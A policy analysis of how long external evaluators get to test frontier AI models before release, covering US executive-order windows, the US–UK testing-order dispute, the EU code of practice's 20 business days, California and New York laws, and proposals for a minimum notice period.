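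The order is even vaguer about a model released straight to the public. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, points out that the order does not define "other trusted partners". If there are no partners, it is unclear which date the 30 days should precede. The word "plan" is also a weakness, because a developer can hand over the model and then bring its launch forward, which gives the government less time without breaking the terms of the order.

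Summaries of the order often miss these details. The Congressional Research Service describes "a window of 30 days", omitting "up to". Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, says the period ends at public release. An evaluator who relied on either summary could overestimate how much time the order offers.

The order also would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at cyberattacks. It offers "the Federal Government" access, but does not mention METR, Apollo Research or any other independent evaluator, and it does not reserve any of the time for CAISI. The NSA decides which models are covered, and the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, is only one of the bodies the drafters had to consult. The order does not specify whether the time the NSA takes to decide if a model is covered would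 count towards the 30 days.

Even so, the government could get more time than the voluntary text suggests. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models, and Anthropic withdrew them from everyone. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House wanted GPT-5.6 to go only to a small group of approved partners before any wider launch. Forlini gives 9 July as the model's debut, two weeks later. A company that has just seen a rival withdraw its models may not feel entirely free to refuse a voluntary review. But such pressure doesn't give evaluators a schedule they can plan around, and an administration can apply it to one launch and not the next.

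### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until 1 August to design the framework. The White House announced on 3 August that it had met the deadline, and officials went through the document with companies the next day. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, only participating companies would learn the details. CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had still not published the framework.

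The order classifies the cyber benchmark, but it does not classify the framework or require its publication. An official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* came closest to giving a reason for withholding the framework, saying that just because something is unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The remark shows that the White House felt free to withhold the framework, but doesn't explain why it wanted to. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to secret, voluntary rules for such an important technology.

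The government has sensible reasons to keep parts of such a framework secret. If it published the threshold for a covered model, developers might train or test their models to stay just under it, and publishing the tests could give attackers ideas. Publishing a minimum testing period would not carry those risks. The White House could publish the number of days, the event that ends the period and the agencies that receive access, while keeping the benchmark classified.

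Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether the agencies added a minimum that the order lacks, or whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner. The second question became important for Britain within weeks.

Reports from the August meeting revealed one large exclusion. GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks* cites people familiar with the discussions who said the government planned to review only closed models, which developers keep under their own control. This would spare open-model developers a delay, but testing before release matters most for open models because their release can't be reversed.

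### Who tests first

Politico reported on 24 September 2026 that the White House wanted American agencies to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's new models before the UK AI Security Institute did. Stan (2026) adds in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

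It is unclear when this policy began. A senior American official told Politico that it "has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that the American instruction prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. If so, the policy predated Politico's report by more than three weeks. But UK AISI got GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September, two days after Mythos 5.1 launched. Perhaps American agencies had finished with GPT-6 Astra early enough for the British to follow, or perhaps officials applied the policy less consistently than the quotation suggests.

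The administration's stated aim was to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. This is partly reasonable, since a model that can find flaws in widely used software could find them in American government systems. But fixing vulnerable systems can take far longer than testing a model. If the UK has to wait for the US to finish these fixes, and the developer will not postpone its launch, the UK may not get the model in time to test it before release.

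If the two institutes test a model one after the other within a fixed window, each day the first spends testing shortens the second's time. For example, if a developer can give outsiders 20 working days before launch and transferring access between the institutes takes one of them, the institutes have 19 days to divide between them.

| Arrangement | US working days | UK working days |
|---|---|---|
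| Both institutes test at once | 20 | 20 |
| The US tests first for 10 days | 10 | 9 |
| The US tests first for 15 days | 15 | 4 |
| The US uses the whole window | 20 | 0 |

These figures include days on which no testing happens. If the UK institute needs two days for set-up and three for reporting and the developer's response, a four-day window is too short even without any testing. The institute could save the set-up days by preparing while the US institute was testing, but only if someone had told it the model was coming. Any overrun by the US institute would also shorten the UK institute's time unless the developer postponed the launch.

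The UK institute could have its full 20 days if the developer gave the US institute access earlier, which would mean testing a less finished model, or launched later, which would lose the developer sales. The institutes can avoid this choice by testing in parallel, as they did with an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They divided some of the work and published a joint pre-release evaluation in November 2024.

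Parallel testing saves little time unless the developer provides enough computing capacity for both institutes. Suppose each institute runs the 1.6-billion-token set of tests described earlier, and they share a single connection. At 1 million tokens a minute, they need about 53 hours in total. At 100,000 tokens a minute, they need about 22 days, whether they take turns or work at once.

Sequential testing can also have benefits. The second institute may receive a version closer to the one the public will get, and it can avoid repeating work if the first shares its results. A staged launch could give the US institute time to test before partners receive the model, and the UK institute time before the public does. But for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said only that it was working with the US government to expand access to foreign partners "as quickly as possible", without giving the UK institute a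 date.

### After the reversal

The *Telegraph* reported on 11 October that the administration had withdrawn its request after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. According to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), American developers could again share models with UK AISI before release without getting into trouble with the administration. The withdrawal did not oblige them to do so.

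Narayan said the next day that he was "very confident" Britain would be able to test the latest models. But when Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports both remarks and mentions no guaranteed number of days. An evaluator planning the following year's staffing would be wise to give the second remark more weight.

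The best evidence that access resumed comes from OpenAI. By 10 November, about four weeks after Narayan's speech, UK AISI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra ahead of its release. That date does not show whether American agencies tested it first or how long UK AISI waited.

The position with Anthropic is less clear. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company released the next Mythos model on 9 November, four weeks after the speech. That was enough time for a short evaluation. A dated statement from Anthropic or UK AISI about Mythos 5.2 would be evidence that one took place, but the minister's confidence is not. The reversal also came too late to restore the time the institute had lost with Mythos 5.1, which approved customers had been using since 1 September.

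### Money and staff

The US government wanted to test models first, but its specialist centre is small. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November, puts the centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. That implies roughly $80 million a year for UK AISI.

The comparison probably exaggerates the difference in testing capacity. UK AISI's money also pays for research, and AISI lists more than £15 million in grant funding among its activities. The NSA and other American agencies have their own staff and budgets, which the $10 million does not include. Those agencies may be well equipped for cyber tests, but they are less obviously able to replace CAISI's work on biological and chemical weapons.

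CAISI has also lacked steady leadership. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. Two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead to political pressure on CAISI's findings, while others think it might bring the centre more influence and money.

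A longer window would help CAISI less than its length suggests, because launches now come so close together that the windows would overlap. If developers had given the government the full 30 days before each launch in September 2026, the window for Mythos 5.1 would have opened on 2 August, the one for GPT-6 Astra on 4 August, and those for Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 23 August. From 23 to 31 August, the government would have had five unreleased models to test at once. Some might not have counted as covered models, but even two or three would have been a lot for a small team.

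Once a team is testing full-time, a longer window does not increase the staff time available for each model if new models keep arriving at the same rate. Suppose ten testers receive a new model every ten working days. With a window of ten working days, the whole team can work on one model at a time and give it 100 person-days. With a window of 30 working days, the team has three models at once and can give each a third of its effort, which is again 100 person-days per model. Doing more testing per model would require more staff, better tools or fewer models.

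The longer window would still let testers run slow tests over several days and wait for answers from the developer, and it would give the developer more time to fix any problems the testers find. These are good reasons to ask for more days, but a government that extends the window without hiring more staff should not expect much more expert attention for each model.

CAISI has stopped publishing evaluations, so outsiders will find it hard to judge what it accomplishes in the time it has. Its earlier reports went into some detail. NIST's report on the Chinese model Kimi K3, for instance, records that the model completed The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated network attack, in one of ten attempts, and lists the ways the test was easier than a real attack. Members of Congress began asking in August why such reports had stopped. Without them, the public has to rely mainly on developers' system cards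 to learn how long CAISI had a model and what it found.

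## What commitments, codes and laws say about testing time

AI developers have repeatedly promised to let outsiders test their models, and the EU, California and New York have passed laws about the most capable ones. Of these promises and laws, only the EU's code of practice gives a number of days for the tests. It describes at least 20 business days as appropriate in most cases, and it does so in an example. The other texts leave the length of testing to the developer. (Executive Order 14409 also contains a number, but its 30 days are a maximum for the US government's early access.)

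| Instrument | Does it require external testing? | Number of days | When the clock starts | Consequence of falling short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Yes, before release | None | No clock | None specified |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | No, but companies should consider outside results where appropriate | None | No clock | None specified |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 version | Only if OpenAI thinks it warranted and feasible | None | No clock | Possible fine in California for breaking its own framework |
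| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, February 2026 version | No, but outsiders review some risk reports | None | No clock | The same |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 version | At the company's discretion | None | No clock | The same |
| White House pact, September 2026 | No, but an outside auditor checks the company's controls | None reported | No clock reported | None announced |
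| EU code of practice, 2025 | Yes, with two exemptions | At least 20 business days, as an example | Not stated; the tests must come before the model reaches the EU market | Possible fine under the AI Act |
| California's SB 53 | No, but the developer discloses how far outsiders were involved | None | No clock for tests; a report is due by release | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | None | No clock for tests | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |

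### Early promises and company frameworks

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the Biden White House that they would test new models before release, partly with independent experts. The promise applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market, and it set no minimum time for the experts. Under Biden, leading companies also agreed to share details of their models with the centre now called CAISI and to follow the administration's testing guidelines, according to ABC News.

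At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. These covered more of a model's life, from training to deployment, but were looser about outside involvement. Signatories agreed to assess risks before deployment, consider the results of external evaluations where appropriate, and explain how outsiders were involved, if at all. They also agreed to publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangers a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In practice, this left testing time to each company's own policy.

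The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework provides for outside evaluation when OpenAI judges that a release warrants deeper testing and suitable evaluators are available. It also lets OpenAI adjust its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, but an evaluator could still find the plan changed because of a rival's launch.

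Anthropic has moved some outside scrutiny away from launches. Under the February 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it publishes risk reports every three to six months, and outside experts review them in some circumstances. These reviewers can examine Anthropic's reasoning more thoroughly than a team with three days before a launch. But reading a report is different from testing a model, and a new model may come out months before the next report.

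The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is based on thresholds for dangerous abilities. The company intends to inform the authorities if a model reaches one and poses a serious risk to the public that the company has not reduced. This could alert a government to a dangerous model, but it does not guarantee an evaluator any time to find the danger.

### The White House pact of September 2026

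President Trump and six companies signed the newest promise on 29 September 2026. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, gives its official name as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company is to set up strong internal controls, hire an independent external auditor to check whether the controls work, and have a board committee read the auditor's reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that the companies had already adopted or promised some of these measures.

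Auditing a company's controls is different from evaluating its models. If a company's policy is to give outsiders one week, an auditor can confirm that they got it, but may have no opinion on whether a week was enough. However, a good auditor might see internal emails that an outside evaluator probably never would. Duball cites a *New York Times* report, based on such emails, that OpenAI executives had called for faster model testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks.

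Trump called the pact "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it, but he did not announce any means of enforcing it. ABC News reports that by early November the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. The pact leaves open turning its steps into law later. For now, an evaluator who gets too little time cannot use the pact to ask for more time.

### The EU code's 20 business days

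The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is much more specific. It is meant to help developers comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote the relevant chapter, on safety and security, for models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The people who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have such models.

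Appendix 3.4 of the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists what a developer must give model evaluation teams. The list includes adequate access, information, computing power, staff and engineering support, and enough time to "competently design and/or adapt, debug, execute, and analyse" the tests. How much time is enough depends on the risk, the method and how new the method is. For example, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. Appendix 3.5 extends the same entitlement to independent external evaluators.

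The drafters do not explain why they chose 20 business days. By UK AISI's 2024 estimates, running light tests and then standard tests would take 10 to 20 business days. If they took the full 20, there would be no time left for expert probing or for the developer to respond. Among recorded evaluations, only METR's evaluation of GPT-5 reached 20 business days, and most lasted about a week.

The 20 days also include designing the tests, which an evaluator can do before access to the model begins, and analysing the results, which it can do after access ends. For example, an evaluator could spend eight business days designing a test, two debugging it on an older model, six running it on an early checkpoint of the new model and four analysing the results. Only six of those 20 days would involve the new model, and none would involve the final version.

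Appendix 3.4 doesn't specify a start date for the period or a checkpoint. The latest end date is clearer, because a signatory must complete its full risk assessment before "placing the model on the market", which in EU law means first making it available in the EU. The Act's definition covers products supplied free of charge, so a free public preview probably counts, even under a code name. A release to a few American partners probably doesn't count. A developer could also finish its tests after a US launch but before the European one, when millions of people outside Europe could already be using the model.

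The requirement for adequate computing power, which expressly covers long, parallel and repeat test runs, may help evaluators as much as the 20 business days. An evaluator who has the full 20 days but shares a slow connection with nine other teams could reasonably argue that the developer has not met this requirement. Where appropriate, evaluators should also get the model version with the fewest safeguards.

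### When the code allows a release without outside testing

The code requires signatories to use independent external evaluators for each systemic risk unless one of two exemptions applies. Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. An external evaluation of cyberattack risk therefore does not meet the requirement for biological risk. Few evaluators cover all four, so a developer may have to arrange several evaluations at once.

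The first exemption is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference must have been on the market before the code's publication in July 2025, or must have gone through the full assessment, with its report already at the EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The developer must also know enough about the reference model and have no reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

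1. The developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm in question.
2. It scores no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
3. The developer knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that could materially raise the risk.

OpenAI said it published no safety report on GPT-4.1 because o3 and o4-mini beat it on many benchmarks. That would not have been enough under these conditions, which cover all the relevant benchmarks. OpenAI also could not have used o3 as the reference model, because it had not yet released o3. A developer that has two new models and wants to release the weaker one first must either compare it with an older model or finish assessing the stronger one.

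The exemption applies to each risk separately, so a new model that is better at hacking but no better at biology could need an outside cyber evaluator but no outside biologist. The developer makes this judgement itself, relying partly on light benchmarks, and justifies it to the AI Office. If the new model and the one it is compared with both score near the maximum on these benchmarks, the scores could hide a real difference between them. The code requires a safety margin for measurement errors but does not specify how wide it must be.

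The second exemption applies when a developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. The developer must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and must have promptly notified the evaluators it identified. Those 20 days cover only the search, so a developer that starts with no evaluator and wants to allow the usual testing period should plan for at least 40 business days, or eight weeks. If the search fails, the developer can go ahead without outside tests, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

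A developer could try to misuse this exemption by offering evaluators three days and then reporting that nobody accepted. The code does not mention this case, but doing so would be hard to reconcile with the developer's duty to give evaluators adequate time. The code also has no rule for when a qualified evaluator cannot reach a verdict in time, as happened to Apollo Research with Claude Opus 4.6.

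### What the AI Office receives

The AI Office does not get its own period to examine a model before launch. Developers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, which may be months before release. The notice need not include a launch date. The main document, the Model Report, is due by the time the developer places the model on the EU market, so a company could send it on the morning of the launch.

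The full report can arrive up to 15 business days after it was due if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and the developer sends an interim report without delay. The interim report has to explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable, and whether and how external evaluators influenced the decision. It doesn't have to describe the access and resources that the evaluators had, or include their own reports. The AI Office may therefore not learn how much time the evaluators had until three weeks after the launch.

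The code deals better with later changes to a model. If a developer deliberately makes a change that undermines its earlier case for the model's safety, it must finish a new assessment and update the report before releasing the changed version. It can reuse any part of the old assessment that still holds. This rule covers quiet updates, although the developer decides which changes are large enough to trigger it.

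After launch, signatories must also give an adequate number of evaluators free access to the most capable released version, to its chain of thought where available, and to a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe. Signatories normally can't delay an evaluator's findings by more than 30 business days.

The public sees much less of this. Signatories need to publish summaries of their reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and not at all for similarly safe models. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025) criticised the chapter for this lack of openness. The number of days an evaluator was given could therefore be recorded only in the AI Office's files.

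### Whether the 20 days are binding

The AI Act requires every company that puts such a model on the EU market to evaluate it and reduce systemic risks, whether or not the company has signed the code. The Act sets no testing period, so the 20 days are not a legal minimum. The code is voluntary, but a company that signs it undertakes to give evaluators adequate time. The 20 days illustrate what that usually means, so a signatory cannot simply ignore them.

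A signatory that gives an evaluator eight days has therefore not automatically broken its commitment, but it needs a reason related to the risk or the method. For example, the evaluator might be repeating an automated test on a model very similar to the last one. A rival's launch the following week would not be a good reason. The signatories also agreed to interpret the code in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a short window is harder to defend on purely commercial grounds.

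The same wording can require more than 20 days. The code makes the time depend on how novel the method is, so an evaluator who needs to build a new test on the scale of UK AISI's Zero Energy could fairly argue that the 20-day example does not apply.

Commentators disagree about how much legal protection signing the code brings. CSET wrote that signing brings a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company that follows the code is complying with the Act. Samwald and colleagues, however, state in the code's objectives that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The difference is smaller than it looks, because a regulator can set aside a presumption when the facts contradict it. But the Act attaches the formal presumption to official European technical standards and treats codes as a way to demonstrate compliance until those exist, so the text of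 the code is the better guide. A developer that allows exactly 20 business days can still fall short if the evaluators' connection was too slow or the version they tested was too old.

The European Commission lists 21 signatories of the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which is the one that covers testing time. Meta declined to sign, and DeepSeek and Z.ai are not on the list. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, developers that don't sign must show that they comply by other means. CSET expects the code to indicate how much rigour regulators will want from non-signatories too, so Meta might still have to explain why an evaluation took much less than 20 days.

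### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the AI Office could not enforce these duties. It held technical discussions with developers instead, as the Commission's AI Act service desk explains. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The EU had recently postponed other parts of the Act, but WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, confirms that it did not postpone this one.

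The Commission can now evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. For developers with a turnover above €500 million, 3% is the larger amount. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that the AI Office can demand documents and commission independent evaluations, including access to source code. It could demand documents showing when each evaluator got access and to which version.

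Missing the 20 days is not in itself grounds for a fine, because the fines are for breaking the Act. To penalise a short evaluation, the Commission would probably have to show that the developer's overall assessment was inadequate and that the lack of time contributed. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines than other companies. No public decision seems to have established yet how short an evaluation can be.

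The AI Office also has few people for this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that its evaluation unit has 36 staff. The drafters of the safety chapter had called for 100 in the office's AI safety unit. The team is small, so the office will presumably rely heavily on what developers and evaluators tell it.

Evaluators now have formal ways to report problems to the EU AI Office. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article on the Chinese business news site Yicai, describes a complaints tool open to any person or organisation and a separate confidential channel for people who work with AI developers. The confidential channel could help testers who fear losing access if they criticise a developer publicly. If a complaint gave the dates of access, the version tested and the tests dropped, the office could check it against the developer's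 Model Report.

### The evaluators' own standard

Evaluators have also tried to set minimum conditions themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent testing organisations that includes METR and Transluce, wrote a standard called AEF-1, which covers the evaluator's independence, access to the model and openness about how it did the work.

A private standard does not bind a developer that hasn't agreed to it, but an evaluator can write one into a contract, where it becomes enforceable like any other term. Small organisations can also cite the standard when a company offers worse conditions, so they don't have to negotiate each condition alone. An evaluator that wants the EU's 20 business days should have the contract state when that period starts and which version of the model it will receive, because the code specifies neither.

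### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a safety framework, which must include how they use outside parties to assess catastrophic risks. By the time they release a new or substantially modified model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and how far outside evaluators were involved.

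The law does not require developers to involve outside evaluators. A developer could truthfully report that no outsiders took part in its assessment and still comply. It could also mention an outside evaluation without giving its length, since "extent" need not mean days. The report still helps anyone trying to reconstruct an evaluator's access, because it has to appear by release day, whereas the full EU report can arrive three weeks late and stay confidential.

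SB 53 could make testing time enforceable in the United States because it requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a company's framework promised outside evaluators 20 business days with the final version, the company could face a fine for giving them only 10. It could amend the framework first, but would have to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The risk of a fine also gives a cautious legal department a good reason to keep any number out of the framework.

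New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to bring it closer to California's SB 53. It mainly requires developers to publish frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like SB 53, it gives evaluators no right to see a model before release and no minimum time with it. Bills now before Congress would go further.

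## Designing a minimum notice period

Three bills now before the US Congress would let the government block a dangerous AI model, but that power is of little use if nobody has had time to find out that the model is dangerous. A minimum notice period would require developers to tell evaluators about a release a set number of days ahead and, ideally, to give them the model for some of those days. The closest provision in force is the EU code's period of 20 business days, which has no starting date. Anyone drafting a fuller rule has to decide how long the period lasts, what starts and ends it, which changes restart it, which releases are exempt, how to keep launch plans secret, and what happens when the time runs out.

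### Current proposals

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced models. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December 2026 (press release, republished by Targeted News Service), is the strictest about launches because developers would need approval before releasing a model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, uses them. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Like the MONITOR Act, it relies on independent verification organisations for testing.

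Hashim and colleagues mention no minimum testing period in any of the three. The SAFE sponsors mention none in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). An approval rule might produce long windows anyway, since a developer that can't launch without a favourable result has good reason to give evaluators time. But the regulator could approve a model in a day. Most of SAFE would take effect only after 18 months, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, evaluators would wait until mid-2028. Beyer said in November that the sponsors wanted more comments from experts, so evaluators still have a chance to ask for a minimum testing period.

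OpenAI made a more detailed proposal about timing in June 2026, in a blueprint for federal law. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reprints it with commentary in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Under the proposal, once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before public release, by a deadline that Congress would set. It could recommend changes but not block a launch. OpenAI did not suggest how many days CAISI should have.

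Other groups have concentrated on who should do the testing. In September, at least 18 organisations, including FAR.AI, which had tested GPT-5's safeguards, wrote to Senate leaders in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They wanted mandatory, independent evaluations and more examination of models before deployment, but did not specify a period. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres act as outside assessors under Executive Order 14409. Mingyan Liu, who wrote it, concedes that adding an assessor takes more time, but considers the delay manageable because the centres already have secure facilities and government contracts. If the centres had to share the order's 30-day maximum with the agencies, though, the agencies would have less time than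 they do now.

It is reasonable to leave a specific notice period out of a statute because testing times change faster than Congress usually amends laws. Congress could address this by setting a low minimum and letting the regulator raise it.

### Two older waiting periods

US law already imposes waiting periods in other fields. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a merger above a certain size must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, then usually wait 30 days before completing it. The wait starts only when the agencies have complete filings, so companies can't shorten it by sending incomplete paperwork early. The agencies can end the wait early if they see no problem, or demand many more documents if they do. Such a demand extends the wait until 30 days after the companies have supplied the documents, which is often months later. After that,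 the companies can complete the merger unless a court stops them.

For many moderate-risk medical devices, the manufacturer must notify the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) at least 90 days before it plans to start selling. It must show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on the market. Although this is called a premarket notification, the manufacturer can't start selling until the FDA clears the device, even if 90 days pass without a response. The FDA also stops its review clock while it waits for answers to its questions, so the process can take much longer than 90 days.

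The merger rule is mostly the better template for AI. Most mergers clear review quickly, and the agencies can keep their time for the few that worry them, much as UK AISI moves from light tests to deeper ones. However, a merger usually stays the same during the review, whereas a developer may retrain its model halfway through. The device rule is more helpful here because a manufacturer that significantly changes a device has to notify the FDA again, but for some changes it can use a shorter procedure that aims for a decision in 30 days.

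### How long the period should last

A fixed notice period is easy to plan around, and outsiders can check compliance by comparing the notice and release dates. It also stops developers from arguing for a shorter wait each time. But a small improvement to an old model has to wait as long as a major advance, so the period is either too long for most releases or too short for the ones that matter most.

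The alternative is to scale the notice period to the size of the jump in ability. Charnock and colleagues scale depth of access in a similar way. They suggest partial access to a model's internals for a significant jump, and full access for a step change or when the decision to launch depends on the results. A drafter could set the number of days in the same way. But nobody knows the size of the jump until someone measures it, and the developer usually measures it first.

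A two-stage period, copied from the merger rule, largely avoids this problem. Suppose a developer releases ten models in a year and two of them turn out to need deeper tests. With a fixed period of 30 working days, the ten waits add up to 300 working days. If every model waits ten working days, and evaluators can add 20 when they find something serious, the total is:

(8 × 10) + (2 × 30) = 140 working days

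The two worrying models get as much time as before. Evaluators have to justify the extension with results, which the developer doesn't need to predict.

UK AISI's 2024 estimates suggest that about 10 working days is enough for light tests and a report. About another 20 working days would allow tailored tests and give the developer some time to respond. But the same tests can take days on a fast connection and weeks on a slow one, so a rule that sets the number of days should also set the speed of access.

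### What starts the clock

The simplest option is to start the notice period when the developer notifies evaluators, because a dated message proves when the period began. But the developer could then give evaluators no access to the model for three weeks and still comply.

If the notice period starts only once evaluators have working access, they can use all of it. The drafter then has to define "working", and a reasonable test is whether the evaluator has completed a small batch of runs at the agreed speed. The rule could also treat access as working after two days unless the evaluator identifies a specific fault, so that an evaluator can't delay a launch by repeatedly calling the connection unsatisfactory.

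Evaluators learn most about the eventual product if the notice period starts when they receive a near-final version. This option also burdens the developer most, because it has to hold a nearly finished model while others test it. The rule should also require the developer to tell evaluators when the version they receive is near-final, which OpenAI did not do when METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

A rule can combine these starting points, for example by requiring 20 working days' notice, with access to a near-final version for at least the last ten. Evaluators could then prepare while the developer finished training, and the developer would lose less time than if it held a finished model for 20 days.

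### Which release ends it

The notice period could end when the model is released to the general public or when anyone outside the company first uses it. Ending it at public release lets a developer give the model to selected partners sooner, which is useful if they are defending hospitals or power grids. There are also far fewer partners than public users, and partners have usually signed contracts. But one careless employee at a partner may be enough to cause a leak, and developers could keep a model in "preview" for months without the period ending. With Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5, first outside use and public release were 63 days apart.

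Ending the notice period at first outside use would cover both partner previews and code-named trials, but "outside use" needs a careful definition because evaluators are also outsiders. The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) treats a model as deployed when a third party can use, modify or copy it, unless the main purpose of sharing it is to develop or evaluate it. Trahan has since revised the bill, but the July wording is a helpful starting point. A partner preview would probably count as deployment under that wording. A code-named trial might not, because the developer could argue that it was evaluating the model with the public's help. A better exception would cover only people who test the model for safety under contract.

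If the notice period ends at release to "trusted partners", as the 30-day period in Executive Order 14409 does, everyone needs to know who counts as a trusted partner. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what they do. This would make it harder for a developer to call an ordinary customer a partner.

SAFE and the letter's signatories also call for evaluators to examine models before internal use. That would address the risks of theft and loss of control inside the company, but a developer may use dozens of checkpoints internally and could not practically give notice of each one. Continuous access would probably work better than a notice period for internal models.

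### When the model changes during the wait

Developers can fairly object to freezing a model for a month. They keep finding bugs, improving training and reacting to users during that time, so a strict freeze would give the public an older and possibly less safe model. If every change restarted the notice period, a developer that fixed a flaw the evaluators had found would have to wait another month, and might learn to put off such fixes until after launch.

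Allowing every change without a retest is no better, because a later checkpoint can be more capable, as the newer version of Claude Mythos Preview probably was. A sensible compromise is to require a short retest for changes that could raise the risk, such as more training, weaker safeguards or new tools, and no extra wait for a filter that only became stricter. The evaluator can first run the same automated tests on both versions. If the scores barely change and the tests are not saturated, most of the earlier findings probably still hold.

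The July U.S. House of Representatives bill has a related category, "substantial modification", which means a significant change in how a model is deployed that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Examples include publishing the weights, adding a feature or letting users fine-tune the model. The government would have 180 days to write more exact criteria. Publishing the weights clearly belongs on the list. But because the definition concerns changes in deployment, a developer might argue that it doesn't cover further training that makes the model better at hacking but leaves the product looking the same. A notice rule should therefore mention training explicitly. OpenAI's blueprint also calls for clear thresholds for re-evaluating later versions, but leaves the government to choose them.

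### Minor updates and urgent fixes

Without an exemption for minor updates, evaluators would spend much of their time on models that barely differ from the last one. An update could be exempt if the developer's benchmark scores stay within an agreed margin and its safeguards are no weaker. The developer should still send a brief notice, so that an evaluator can object if the update looks larger than the developer suggests.

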